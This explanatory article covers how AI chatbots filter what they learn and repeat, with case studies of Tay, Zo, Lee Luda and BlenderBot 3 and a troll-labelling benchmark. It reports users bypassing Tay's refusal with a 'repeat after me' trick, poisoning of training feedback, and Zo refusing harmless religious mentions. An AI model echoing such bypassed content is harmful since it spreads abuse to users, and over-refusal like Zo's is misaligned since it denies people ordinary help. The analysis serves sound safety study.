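# Ethical filtering of what AI assistants learn, store and repeat

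## Where an assistant learns and where a filter can be placed

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training until the model predicts text well. Companies add other parts to this core, such as a store of notes about the user, a search tool or a collection of documents. Harmful material can enter through any of these parts. Ethical filtering screens that material for content that someone has judged harmful, unethical or too sensitive to keep, both before the assistant stores it and before the assistant repeats it. The standard example of what happens without filtering is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which in 2016 repeated the abuse that people typed to it.

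"Harmful" is too vague for a machine to apply, so a company has to turn it into a list of words, a score or a written rule, and then decide where in the system to put the check.

### Four routes into an assistant

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, much of it web pages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses at the next word are close to random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts the model's numbers (its weights) until it ranks likely words highest. OpenAI filters the collection before training to remove hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information.

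OpenAI also says that the finished model keeps no copies of its training text. The weights are not an archive, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can memorise passages and reproduce them. CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that large language models generally contain personal data that someone could extract.

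What a model learns in pretraining lasts as long as the model does, and it is the hardest material to remove because each text's contribution is spread across the weights. Retraining the model without the offending text is the most effective remedy, but it is very expensive. "Machine unlearning" is a less expensive approach that adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the text. The results so far are unreliable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, concludes that common methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it, and that the "forgotten" material can return under hostile prompting or after further training on something unrelated. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three unlearning methods to models that had learned facts about invented authors. When a fact had been removed, the models made up a false answer instead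 of declining to answer.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can include users' conversations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's chats unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic asks its consumer users to choose whether to allow this. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a retention period of five years for the chats of those who agree and 30 days for those who do not, and promised automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

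Training on user chats leaves two traces, the conversation log and the changed weights, and a user can delete only the log. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted chat stays out of future training but remains in models already trained and in training runs already under way. A filter can also lengthen storage. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

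**Assistant memory** consists of notes about a user or a task that an assistant saves and reads again in later conversations. Saving a note does not change the model's weights. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, compare assistant memory to a filing cabinet. Software summarises a conversation or extracts details from it, files the result, and adds the relevant notes to the model's input next time. A note can last until someone deletes it. Deleting everything that came from one remark is harder than deleting a single note. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, so a user has to remove both, along with any copy in files or connected apps.

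Summaries complicate deletion, since one remark can end up in many of them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes LinEra, a system that records which conversation turns each saved memory drew on and makes the memory unreadable when a user deletes one of those turns. How many memories are lost depends on how much conversation the software summarises at a time, which is decided before any user asks for a deletion. In one test, when the software had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the turns destroyed 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score on later questions fell by half. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion destroyed 3.8% of them and the score barely changed.

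**Retrieved documents** are files or web pages that the assistant searches and reads before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system stores the documents and an index for finding them. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files uploaded as knowledge for a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) stay until the owner deletes that GPT, and OpenAI then schedules them for deletion within 30 days. This route is the easiest to clean because an operator can find a document and delete it. But CNIL notes that people may attribute a fact to the model when it came from an attached document store, and a third party may run that store. An assistant with web search can also find the deleted fact again.

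### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a user types, "My neighbour Dana has schizophrenia, and people like that shouldn't be allowed near children." The sentence contains a private medical fact about someone else, a hostile generalisation and perhaps a sincere worry. The checks described below are drawn from different systems, and no single company runs exactly this sequence.

The check that takes the least work to run is a blocklist, a fixed list of words or sites used to flag or remove texts. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveys 55 technical reports on language models, describes a much-studied list that flags any sentence containing one of its words. That list would pass the sentence about Dana, which contains no slur or obscenity, but would flag a message that quoted a slur to object to it.

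A classifier comes next. It is a model that gives a piece of text a score or a label. A score of 0.62 for hate speech expresses the classifier's confidence that the text breaks a rule, not how much harm the text would do. Another classifier might score the same text quite differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran identical synthetic sentences through seven systems. Attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.417 on one system and 0.943 on another.

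Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a sentence. If a sentence scores between 0.5 and 0.7, the system flags it when the threshold is 0.5 and lets it through when the threshold is 0.7. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Foundry platform uses coarser thresholds, with the customer choosing low, medium or high as the lowest severity to flag. The platform can run the check in four places: on the user's message, on a request the assistant sends to an outside tool, on what the tool sends back, and on the final answer. Each model comes with a default set of checks, and an agent built on a model inherits that model's set unless the customer assigns the agent another. If an agent's settings include no check on tool traffic, that traffic goes unscanned, even if the model's own settings are stricter.

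A flagged sentence can then meet several fates:

- **Removal.** The developer drops it from the training set, or the assistant does not save it.
- **Rewriting.** Software replaces "Dana" and "schizophrenia" with placeholders. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a system, MemPrivacy, that does this on the user's own device, so that the company's servers never receive the originals.
- **Human review.** A person reads the proposed note before the system commits it to memory.
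- **Storage with a label.** The system keeps the sentence and records its sensitivity, its date and its provenance, meaning where it came from. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 did something similar with web text, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier: they detected toxic passages, left them in, and used the labels at a later stage.

All of this is write-time screening, which checks material when the system is about to store it. Read-time screening checks stored material when the system is about to use or repeat it. Months later, the user asks for help with a message to the residents' association, and a search of the saved notes finds the one about Dana. One check determines whether the note should reach the model, and a final one screens the draft answer before the user sees it. By then the original sentence may also be in a chat log and a training set, where different screens apply or none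 do.

### Storing and repeating

Bans on storing and repeating information are separate rules, and a company can obey one while breaking the other. Xu and colleagues distinguish the operations involved. Data deletion removes a source record, and state deletion removes an item from a memory, an index or a cache. Parametric unlearning tries to remove the information's influence from the model's weights. Behavioural suppression only blocks an output, and may leave the underlying information recoverable. Suppression can satisfy a ban on repeating information but not a ban on storing it.

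French regulatory guidance makes the same distinction. CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective response to an erasure request because it removes the data from the model itself. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends output filters, which leave the data in the model, provided the company can show that the filters are effective and hard to get around. ChatGPT users have a similar option in the "Don't mention this again" button, which reduces future references to a fact but, according to OpenAI, does not delete the source.

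Sometimes an assistant should store material without repeating it. Abusive language is one example, since a model that has never seen any will struggle to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a series of models trained on increasing amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more of it became better at classifying toxic content. They also produced more toxic text at first, but standard techniques then reduced their toxicity more easily. The paper adds that too much toxic text may reverse this advantage, and its experiments covered only toxicity, so the result does not justify leaving everything in the training data.

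Other material is suitable for some users but not for others. Sampson and Bogen give the example of a company where the human resources team may see employee records and other staff may not. An assistant serving both groups needs the records in its document store, but it must check who is asking, because the text alone doesn't show who may see it. Lin, Hao and colleagues report experiments in which a shared memory store returned one user's entries to another. Separate stores for each user blocked the leak, as did a check on who owned each entry.

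Banning an assistant from repeating information can require storing more data. The obvious way to stop it from naming people who have objected is to keep a list of their names, which is itself a sensitive file. CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in any output, and warns that a list of objectors can change the pattern of a model's answers enough to reveal who is on it.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

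Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags.

If 1% of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents and misses 1,000. It also removes 19,800 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only 9,000 of the 28,800 documents it removes are harmful, so its precision is about 31%.

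The reason is that harmful documents are rare. If *p* is the share of harmful items, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same filter has a precision of 98% on a test set where half the documents are harmful, but only about 4% where one document in a thousand is harmful. Precision measured in a laboratory test is therefore a poor guide to precision in live use, unless harmful items are about as common in both.

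Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The rates in the other two rows are invented for illustration, but the direction of change holds generally.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Acceptable removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 9,800 | 200 | 99,000 | 9% |
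| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 75% |

No row is best for every purpose. In pretraining, the middle setting removes 2% of the good text and cuts the harmful share of what remains from 1% to about 0.1%. A developer with text to spare may accept that loss. If the documents are people's messages, the same 19,800 mistakes affect users who did nothing wrong. The harm from a miss also depends on what the filter missed. One more insult in a training set hardly matters, but one set of working instructions for a weapon might.

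### Who decides, what they judge, who pays

The arithmetic holds only if somebody already knows which 10,000 documents are harmful, so the first question about any filter is who defines harm. Often the developer does, in private. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the report on Google's Gemini described its safety filtering only as following Google's own policies, and that the reports on ten other models did not mention a harm filter for pretraining data.

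Filters can also be applied to different units, such as a word, a document, a user or a source, and the choice can decide the outcome. A word list passes the sentence about Dana, but a classifier that evaluates the whole sentence may block it. A rule applied to the user would take into account everything else that person had written. A list of banned websites would block every page on a site because of some of them.

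Finally, filtering errors affect some groups more than others. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a common word list to samples of web text, it removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers they tried showed a clear gap in the same direction, and the third showed almost none. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated a group's name alone as a sign of hate. The services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against abuse, and they missed hostility in coded language. They removed too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and let through too much veiled abuse against them.

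## Tay, Zo and Lee Luda: chatbots that repeated what people said

### Tay: echoes and learned replies

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets later. By then Tay had posted tweets that denied the Holocaust, called for a race war and harassed prominent women in video gaming. One tweet, which Fortune (2016) reproduced, blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks and said Hitler would have done a better job than the president at the time, whom it called a monkey.

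Before the launch, Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, on writing by professional comedians. After the launch, Tay also took in what users typed. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations with each person to tailor its speech to that person. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a main database that grew with every conversation. A shared database lets one person's abuse turn up in replies to everybody else, while notes about one user affect only that user.

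Tay produced much of its worst output without learning it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, so the user started a game of "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. Many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler.

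Tay could repeat a user's words without storing them, so screening at the point of storage would have had nothing to check. A check on the outgoing tweet could have stopped the repetition. Tay evidently had some way to decline a subject, but users could bypass it with the command to repeat.

Tay also made remarks that nobody had told it to repeat. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". The answer could have come from what users typed that day, from the original training data, or from a stock retort that happens to fit almost any question of the form "did that happen?". Outsiders can't tell which, since Microsoft declined to explain how Tay worked. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes "repeat after me" as a function that Microsoft programmed, but Tay may have picked up the habit from users.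 The tweets may not all have come from the software, either. Late in its short run, Tay posted several almost identical replies in favour of gender equality, and some journalists suspected that staff had begun to write or steer its answers.

Accounts of Tay's filters differ too. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and it gave safe, canned answers on a few subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. Schlesinger and colleagues report that other developers of Twitter bots could not believe Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist for hate speech. Both accounts may be true, since a list of obscenities doesn't necessarily include ethnic slurs. A blocklist of slurs would have caught some of the tweets, but not "It was made up", which contains no offensive word.

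In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. There was an organised effort, in which users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan spread the word and joined in. Nothing like it had happened to Microsoft's similar chatbots in China and Japan. But coordination explains only the volume of abuse, because a single user could make Tay post any sentence by asking for it.

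Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, had a stricter rule about learning. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that its bots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything before the bot retains it for all users. She said 4chan users tried several times to corrupt one of these bots, Mitsuku, and failed. Human screening at write time would have protected Tay's shared database, but it wouldn't have stopped the echoes, which were public on Twitter as soon as Tay posted them. Because Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, the screening would also have required many people or very selective learning.

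### Zo: refusing the subject

In December 2016 Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, first on the messaging app Kik and later on Facebook Messenger and other services. Zo ran on the same technology as Tay, which Microsoft said had since evolved. Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

Such a rule can prevent offensive answers that a list of slurs would miss. The word "Holocaust" in a question triggers it, so the bot never gives an answer like "It was made up". But harmless questions containing the word trigger it too.

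A reporter for Quartz chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year and documented that drawback. In the clearest test, "I get bullied sometimes" brought sympathy and a question about what had happened, but adding "for being Muslim" brought a canned refusal to discuss religion or politics. Zo brushed off a mention of a song played at a bar mitzvah, but answered "We have church on Sunday" with a friendly reply about fitting it in before work. Mentioning Iraq or Iran caused trouble even in a greeting. If the user persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

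After Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo reacted more mildly to some of these words. When "Jews" or "Arabs" came up, it tried to change the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft would not say why "bar mitzvah" triggered a refusal. A spokesperson described a mixture of machine learning, rules and human intervention, so the trigger may not have been a simple word list. For users, the effect was the same, because a flagged word led to the same outcome regardless of context.

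One reporter's tests can't give a false positive rate, but they do show that Zo wrongly turned away Jewish and Muslim teenagers who mentioned their own lives. Microsoft had released this chatbot for teenagers as its remedy after trolls used Tay to attack Jews and Muslims. Quartz also points out that bar mitzvahs are much more likely to come up among teenagers than among trolls. If so, most of the messages the rule caught were innocent, as happens with any filter when the harm it looks for is rare.

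The person who writes a blocklist sometimes accepts this trade-off knowingly. Schlesinger and colleagues examine wordfilter, a public blocklist for Twitter bots that rejects a draft tweet if any run of letters in it matches an entry. An entry meant to catch a slur against Pakistanis also blocks the word "Pakistan". Wordfilter's creator put recall ahead of precision, saying he was willing to lose "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to avoid missing slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues object that the bot then can't discuss a whole country and its diaspora. They would rather train chatbots on a wide range of conversations about race, including ones that challenge racism. Such collections take money and labour to build, and Schlesinger and colleagues were proposing a research programme, so they had no working chatbot to compare with Zo.

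Despite its caution, Zo produced offensive remarks. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent" in only its fourth message of the conversation, in reply to a question about healthcare. It also offered an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden when the reporter typed only bin Laden's name.

The two misses had different causes. Bin Laden's name was apparently not on whatever list Zo used. The healthcare question contained nothing to flag. The sensitive word appeared only in Zo's reply, so no check on incoming messages could have caught it. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. Some of the strictness that Quartz encountered over the following year may have resulted from those changes. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

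Another option is to assess users rather than individual words. Automat, a company that built customer-service bots, used "troll models" to distinguish angry customers from people who swore at its bots for fun. Meta later took this idea much further with its chatbot BlenderBot 3.

### Lee Luda: replies from private chats

Tay repeated what strangers told it in an effort to corrupt it, while Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, repeated the words of people who did not know it was using them.

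Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Luda (Iruda in Korean), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. In January 2021 the company suspended it after complaints about its comments on minorities.

The company already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed the emotions in people's chats on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. These apps had collected about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, an average of more than 15,000 each. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Scatter Lab used the whole collection to train the algorithms and put about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a response database. Luda answered its users by selecting a message from this database.

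So Luda chose its replies from stored sentences instead of composing them. In a system of this kind, a trained model selects the sentence that best fits the conversation so far. A real woman had once typed each reply to somebody else. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on the messages without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. A modern language model might reproduce such a detail if it had memorised it, but if one of Luda's stored sentences contained a friend's name or address, the software could send it to a stranger word for word.

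A chatbot that picks its replies from a fixed database is, in one way, the easiest kind to clean. Every possible reply exists before anyone uses the chatbot, so a developer can search all 100 million for phone numbers and delete what turns up. Hostility is harder to find because it often depends on the question. "I can't stand them" is an ordinary text about a neighbour's dogs, but it expresses hatred when it answers a question about gay people. A filter that checks each stored sentence on its own would miss this, so the developer would need to check the question and reply together.

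Published accounts mostly describe Luda's remarks by type. The Future of Privacy Forum lists vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist language. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) attributes the complaints that preceded the suspension to remarks about sexual minorities. These accounts do not establish whether the sentences were already hateful when the women typed them or became so when Luda matched them to a new question.

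### Eight violations

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports the violations. Five concerned the two older apps, two concerned Luda itself, and the last concerned files that Scatter Lab had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

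1. failing to inform the apps' users properly and obtain their clear consent;
2. collecting data from children under 14 through the apps without a guardian's consent;
3. processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
4. keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts;
5. failing to destroy, or store separately, the data of people who had been inactive for over a year;
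6. collecting data from children under 14 through Luda without a guardian's consent;
7. using KakaoTalk messages to train and run Luda, which went beyond the purpose of collection;
8. publishing supposedly pseudonymised messages that still contained identifying details.

The seventh was central to the case. Scatter Lab's terms for the two apps mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement. The commission held that nobody reading that phrase would expect their private chats to be used to build a chatbot.

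The eighth involved the GitHub files, which from October 2019 to January 2021 included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. Scatter Lab had removed surnames, but 22 given names and 34 locations remained, along with people's gender and their relationships to one another. Such details can undo partial filtering, because a given name that identifies hardly anyone by itself may well identify someone when combined with a location and a relationship.

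Text At collected data from about 48,000 children, Science of Love from 120,000 and Luda from 39,000. None of the three services had an age limit.

Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won (then about US$92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. That was roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Penalties have risen since. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the law used to cap the surcharge at 3% of the revenue connected with the violation. Since 2023 the starting point has been 3% of total revenue, though a company may exclude revenue it can show is unrelated. The change makes a big difference for a start-up whose offending product was only weeks old.

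Scatter Lab accepted responsibility. Yonhap reported that the company promised to restrict use by children under 14 and strengthen its protection of personal data. These changes addressed the regulator's findings but not what Luda had said about minorities.

### The users' lawsuit

Some of the people whose chats Scatter Lab had used also sued. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that about 300 were ready to join at the start, in January 2021. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour on 12 June 2025.

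Scatter Lab also argued that it did not need consent, because Korean law allows companies to process pseudonymised data without it for scientific research. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, that the data was not sufficiently pseudonymised, and that the training was not scientific research. The last finding has the broadest implications, because if commercial training counted as research, developers would seldom need anyone's permission once they had masked the names.

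The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. In July 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that Scatter Lab had appealed. Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

According to Chambers, Korea's data protection act has no class action for damages, so people have to bring their own claims, although English-language reports call this suit a class action. Requiring individual claims limits what the judgment can cost. Three hundred plaintiffs at the top rate would receive 120 million won, not much more than the regulator's fine, while all 600,000 users would receive 60 billion won even at the bottom rate.

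### What the law could do about the hateful remarks

Luda had become notorious for hateful speech, but none of the eight violations concerned it, because the act regulates information about identifiable people. The act gives extra protection to "sensitive" facts about a person, such as their health, sex life, race or political opinions. A remark that disabled people are disgusting offends millions, but the act doesn't cover it because it contains nobody's personal data.

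If Scatter Lab had obtained informed consent from every adult, excluded every child and deleted every name, Luda could still have sent the same insults, and the commission would have had no case. Data protection law can affect such remarks only when an order to stop using a set of messages happens to cover hateful ones. Luda's remarks ended in January 2021 because the public complained and Scatter Lab responded, more than three months before the commission's decision.

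South Korea has since addressed the problem more directly. In April 2022, its National Human Rights Commission issued AI guidelines that include a ban on discrimination, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). A regulator could not have fined Scatter Lab under these guidelines, because they are not a statute.

The country's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding, but according to Chambers it prohibits no category of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so and label what it produces. Heavier duties apply to systems in fields such as healthcare, hiring and credit, and to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If a companion chatbot like Luda generated its replies, its company would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine. None of the duties Chambers describes is aimed at what such a chatbot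 says about minorities, although the act's detailed rules were still unfinished in March 2026.

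## BlenderBot 3: telling helpful teachers from hostile ones

In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that adults in the United States could talk to on a public website. Meta wanted it to improve from those conversations and, with Tay in mind, planned for people who would try to corrupt it. In its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI described learning from "helpful teachers" while ignoring people who try to trick the model into toxic replies. Meta published the conversations, the ratings and the filtering experiments, so outsiders can still see how well the filters worked, although the chatbot itself is long out of date.

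As Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3*, Meta collected conversations and retrained the model later in large batches, rather than while people were talking to it. This gave researchers time to filter the conversations. Unlike Scatter Lab, Meta also asked for permission. Users accepted terms that allowed Meta to release their conversations for research, and they could untick a box to keep any conversation out. They also promised not to type personal information and not to provoke the bot into offensive remarks, though many broke the second promise.

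### Checks on messages, replies and feedback

BlenderBot 3 had two general screens, a keyword list and a classifier that labelled text safe or unsafe. Both checked the user's message and then the bot's draft reply, and if either screen flagged either text, the bot changed the subject. Self-harm and medical topics such as covid had separate checks with prepared answers. The classifier also considered the earlier conversation, so in principle it could catch replies that are hateful only in context, which a sentence-by-sentence check of Luda's database would have missed. Changing the subject had the same drawback as it did for Zo, and Meta AI acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic.

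As a further check, users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could pick a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate" or "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. In the first few days, users flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages, fewer than 300, as inappropriate.

The classifier was poorly prepared for conversations with the public. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tested it on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored between 80 and 94 on four public test sets but 51 on BlenderBot 3's own conversations. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier had already been running on the website, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had missed. Further training on rated messages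 from the website raised its score on BlenderBot 3's conversations to 98. Its score on one of the public sets, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, fell from 86 to 79, although Xu and colleagues describe performance on the public sets as unaffected.

### What people typed

Meta eventually gathered over 353,000 conversations containing 6.2 million messages, along with 155,000 items of feedback. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 of the conversations, from August to November 2022. They report that about 70% of participants held "standard" conversations, while about 30% were adversarial (testing what the bot could be made to say) or sent toxic messages.

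The 30% figure is less firm than it sounds. Xu and colleagues classified conversations rather than people, and counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flag was enough. They call the split "relatively arbitrary" and report that 26% of conversations count as adversarial at the 5% threshold, 42% at 2%, and 47% at 1%.

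The setting also affected how many conversations were adversarial. There were far fewer during a small trial that Meta advertised before the press coverage. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rate a sample of messages. Three people judged each one, and the majority decided.

| Rating | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
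|---|---|---|---|
| Human messages rated good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Bot messages rated good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Human messages rated inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages rated inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The bot behaved better than the people did, even in adversarial conversations. Scaling the table's ratings up to all the human messages gives a rough estimate of 164,000 inappropriate ones in the adversarial group and 84,000 in the standard group. A developer who discarded every adversarial conversation would therefore remove about two thirds of the inappropriate human messages. But only 23% of the discarded messages would be inappropriate, and about 324,000 good ones would be lost.

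Feedback needed screening as well. Users had flagged 2,272 bot messages as inappropriate, but the crowdworkers rated 45.8% of those good. A developer who treated every flag as proof of harm would have taught the model to avoid about a thousand acceptable replies. Trolls don't explain much of the disagreement, because the crowdworkers rated 44% of flagged messages good in standard conversations and 50% in adversarial ones. People disagree about what is rude, and the user may have seen something in the conversation that a crowdworker missed. The flags were still informative, since the crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the bot's unflagged messages good.

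### SafetyMix: a test with known trolls

A troll filter is hard to test on real conversations because nobody knows for certain who the trolls are. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark with invented users whose honesty the researchers control. The users' messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier project, and a tenth of them are unsafe. Half of the pool is ordinary messages, and the other half is messages designed to fool a classifier, such as hostile remarks without swear words.

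Each invented user supplies about ten messages and marks each one safe or unsafe. A classifier trains on 200 of these labelled messages, then sorts 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The error rate gives equal weight to mistakes on safe and on unsafe text, so guessing would score 50%. "Helpers" label correctly. In the main tests half the users are helpers and the other half are trolls of a single type:

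- **Ordinary trolls** send ordinary messages and give 80% of them the wrong label.
- **Master trolls** do the same with messages designed to fool a classifier.
- **Lazy trolls** label most of their messages at random.
- **Safe trolls** mark everything safe, and **unsafe trolls** mark everything unsafe.
- **Gaslight trolls** send only harmful messages of the difficult kind and mark them all safe.

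### From judging messages to judging people

All the filters start with the same procedure. The researchers divide the training data into several parts, hold one part back, train a classifier on the rest, and use it to predict labels for the held-back part. They repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it, and they treat a label as suspicious if it conflicts with the prediction.

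**Per-example removal** deletes every message whose label conflicts with the prediction. It ignores who sent it.

**Per-user removal** counts the conflicts for each user. If the share exceeds a threshold, it deletes everything that user sent.

**The combined method** deletes the worst users entirely, then goes through the remaining users' messages and deletes the suspicious ones.

**The soft score** never deletes a user outright. It gives each message *x* a score that mixes the message's own trustworthiness with that of its sender:

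score(*x*) = *a* · *f*(*x*) + (1 − *a*) · *g*(the user's other examples)

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier assigned to the label the user chose. If a user marks a message safe and the classifier puts the chance that it is unsafe at 0.4, then *f* is 0.6. The function *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages, and *a* sets how much weight the message itself gets. The score depends only on the message when *a* = 1, and only on the user's other messages when *a* = 0. The paper's text reverses this in one place, but the formula is clear. The filter removes any message that scores below a cut-off.

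Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the cut-off is also 0.5. Anna's other examples average 0.8 and Ben's average 0.2.

| Example | *f* | Sender's average | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, borderline message | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Ben, the same message and label | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Remove |
| Anna, obvious mistake | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Remove |
| Ben, clearly correct label | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.575 | Keep |

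Anna and Ben sent the same borderline message with the same label, but the filter keeps only Anna's. With *a* at 0.5, strong evidence about a message can still outweigh its sender's record. If *a* drops to 0.2, the filter removes Ben's correct label, which scores 0.35, and keeps Anna's mistake, which scores 0.66.

### Where the filters worked and where they failed

The table gives the classifier's final error rate. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to delete the bad data.

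| Method | No trolls | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined method | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
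| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% that perfect removal achieved. It caught 83% of the trolls' bad examples, and the error fell even though 46% of what it removed was fine. In this test, a wrong label hurt the classifier more than a missing one.

Filtering only by deleting whole users worked less well than ignoring who sent each message (23% against 19%). An ordinary troll still labels a fifth of the messages correctly, and per-user removal discards those. It also keeps every mistake made by users who stay under the threshold. The sender's record therefore helped mainly when the filter also checked individual messages.

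Against gaslight trolls, no method improved on the 21% error rate of unfiltered training, and all the methods in the table did worse. Soft bootstrapping, which is not in the table, matched the 21%. It keeps all the data and blends each user's label with the classifier's own prediction during training.

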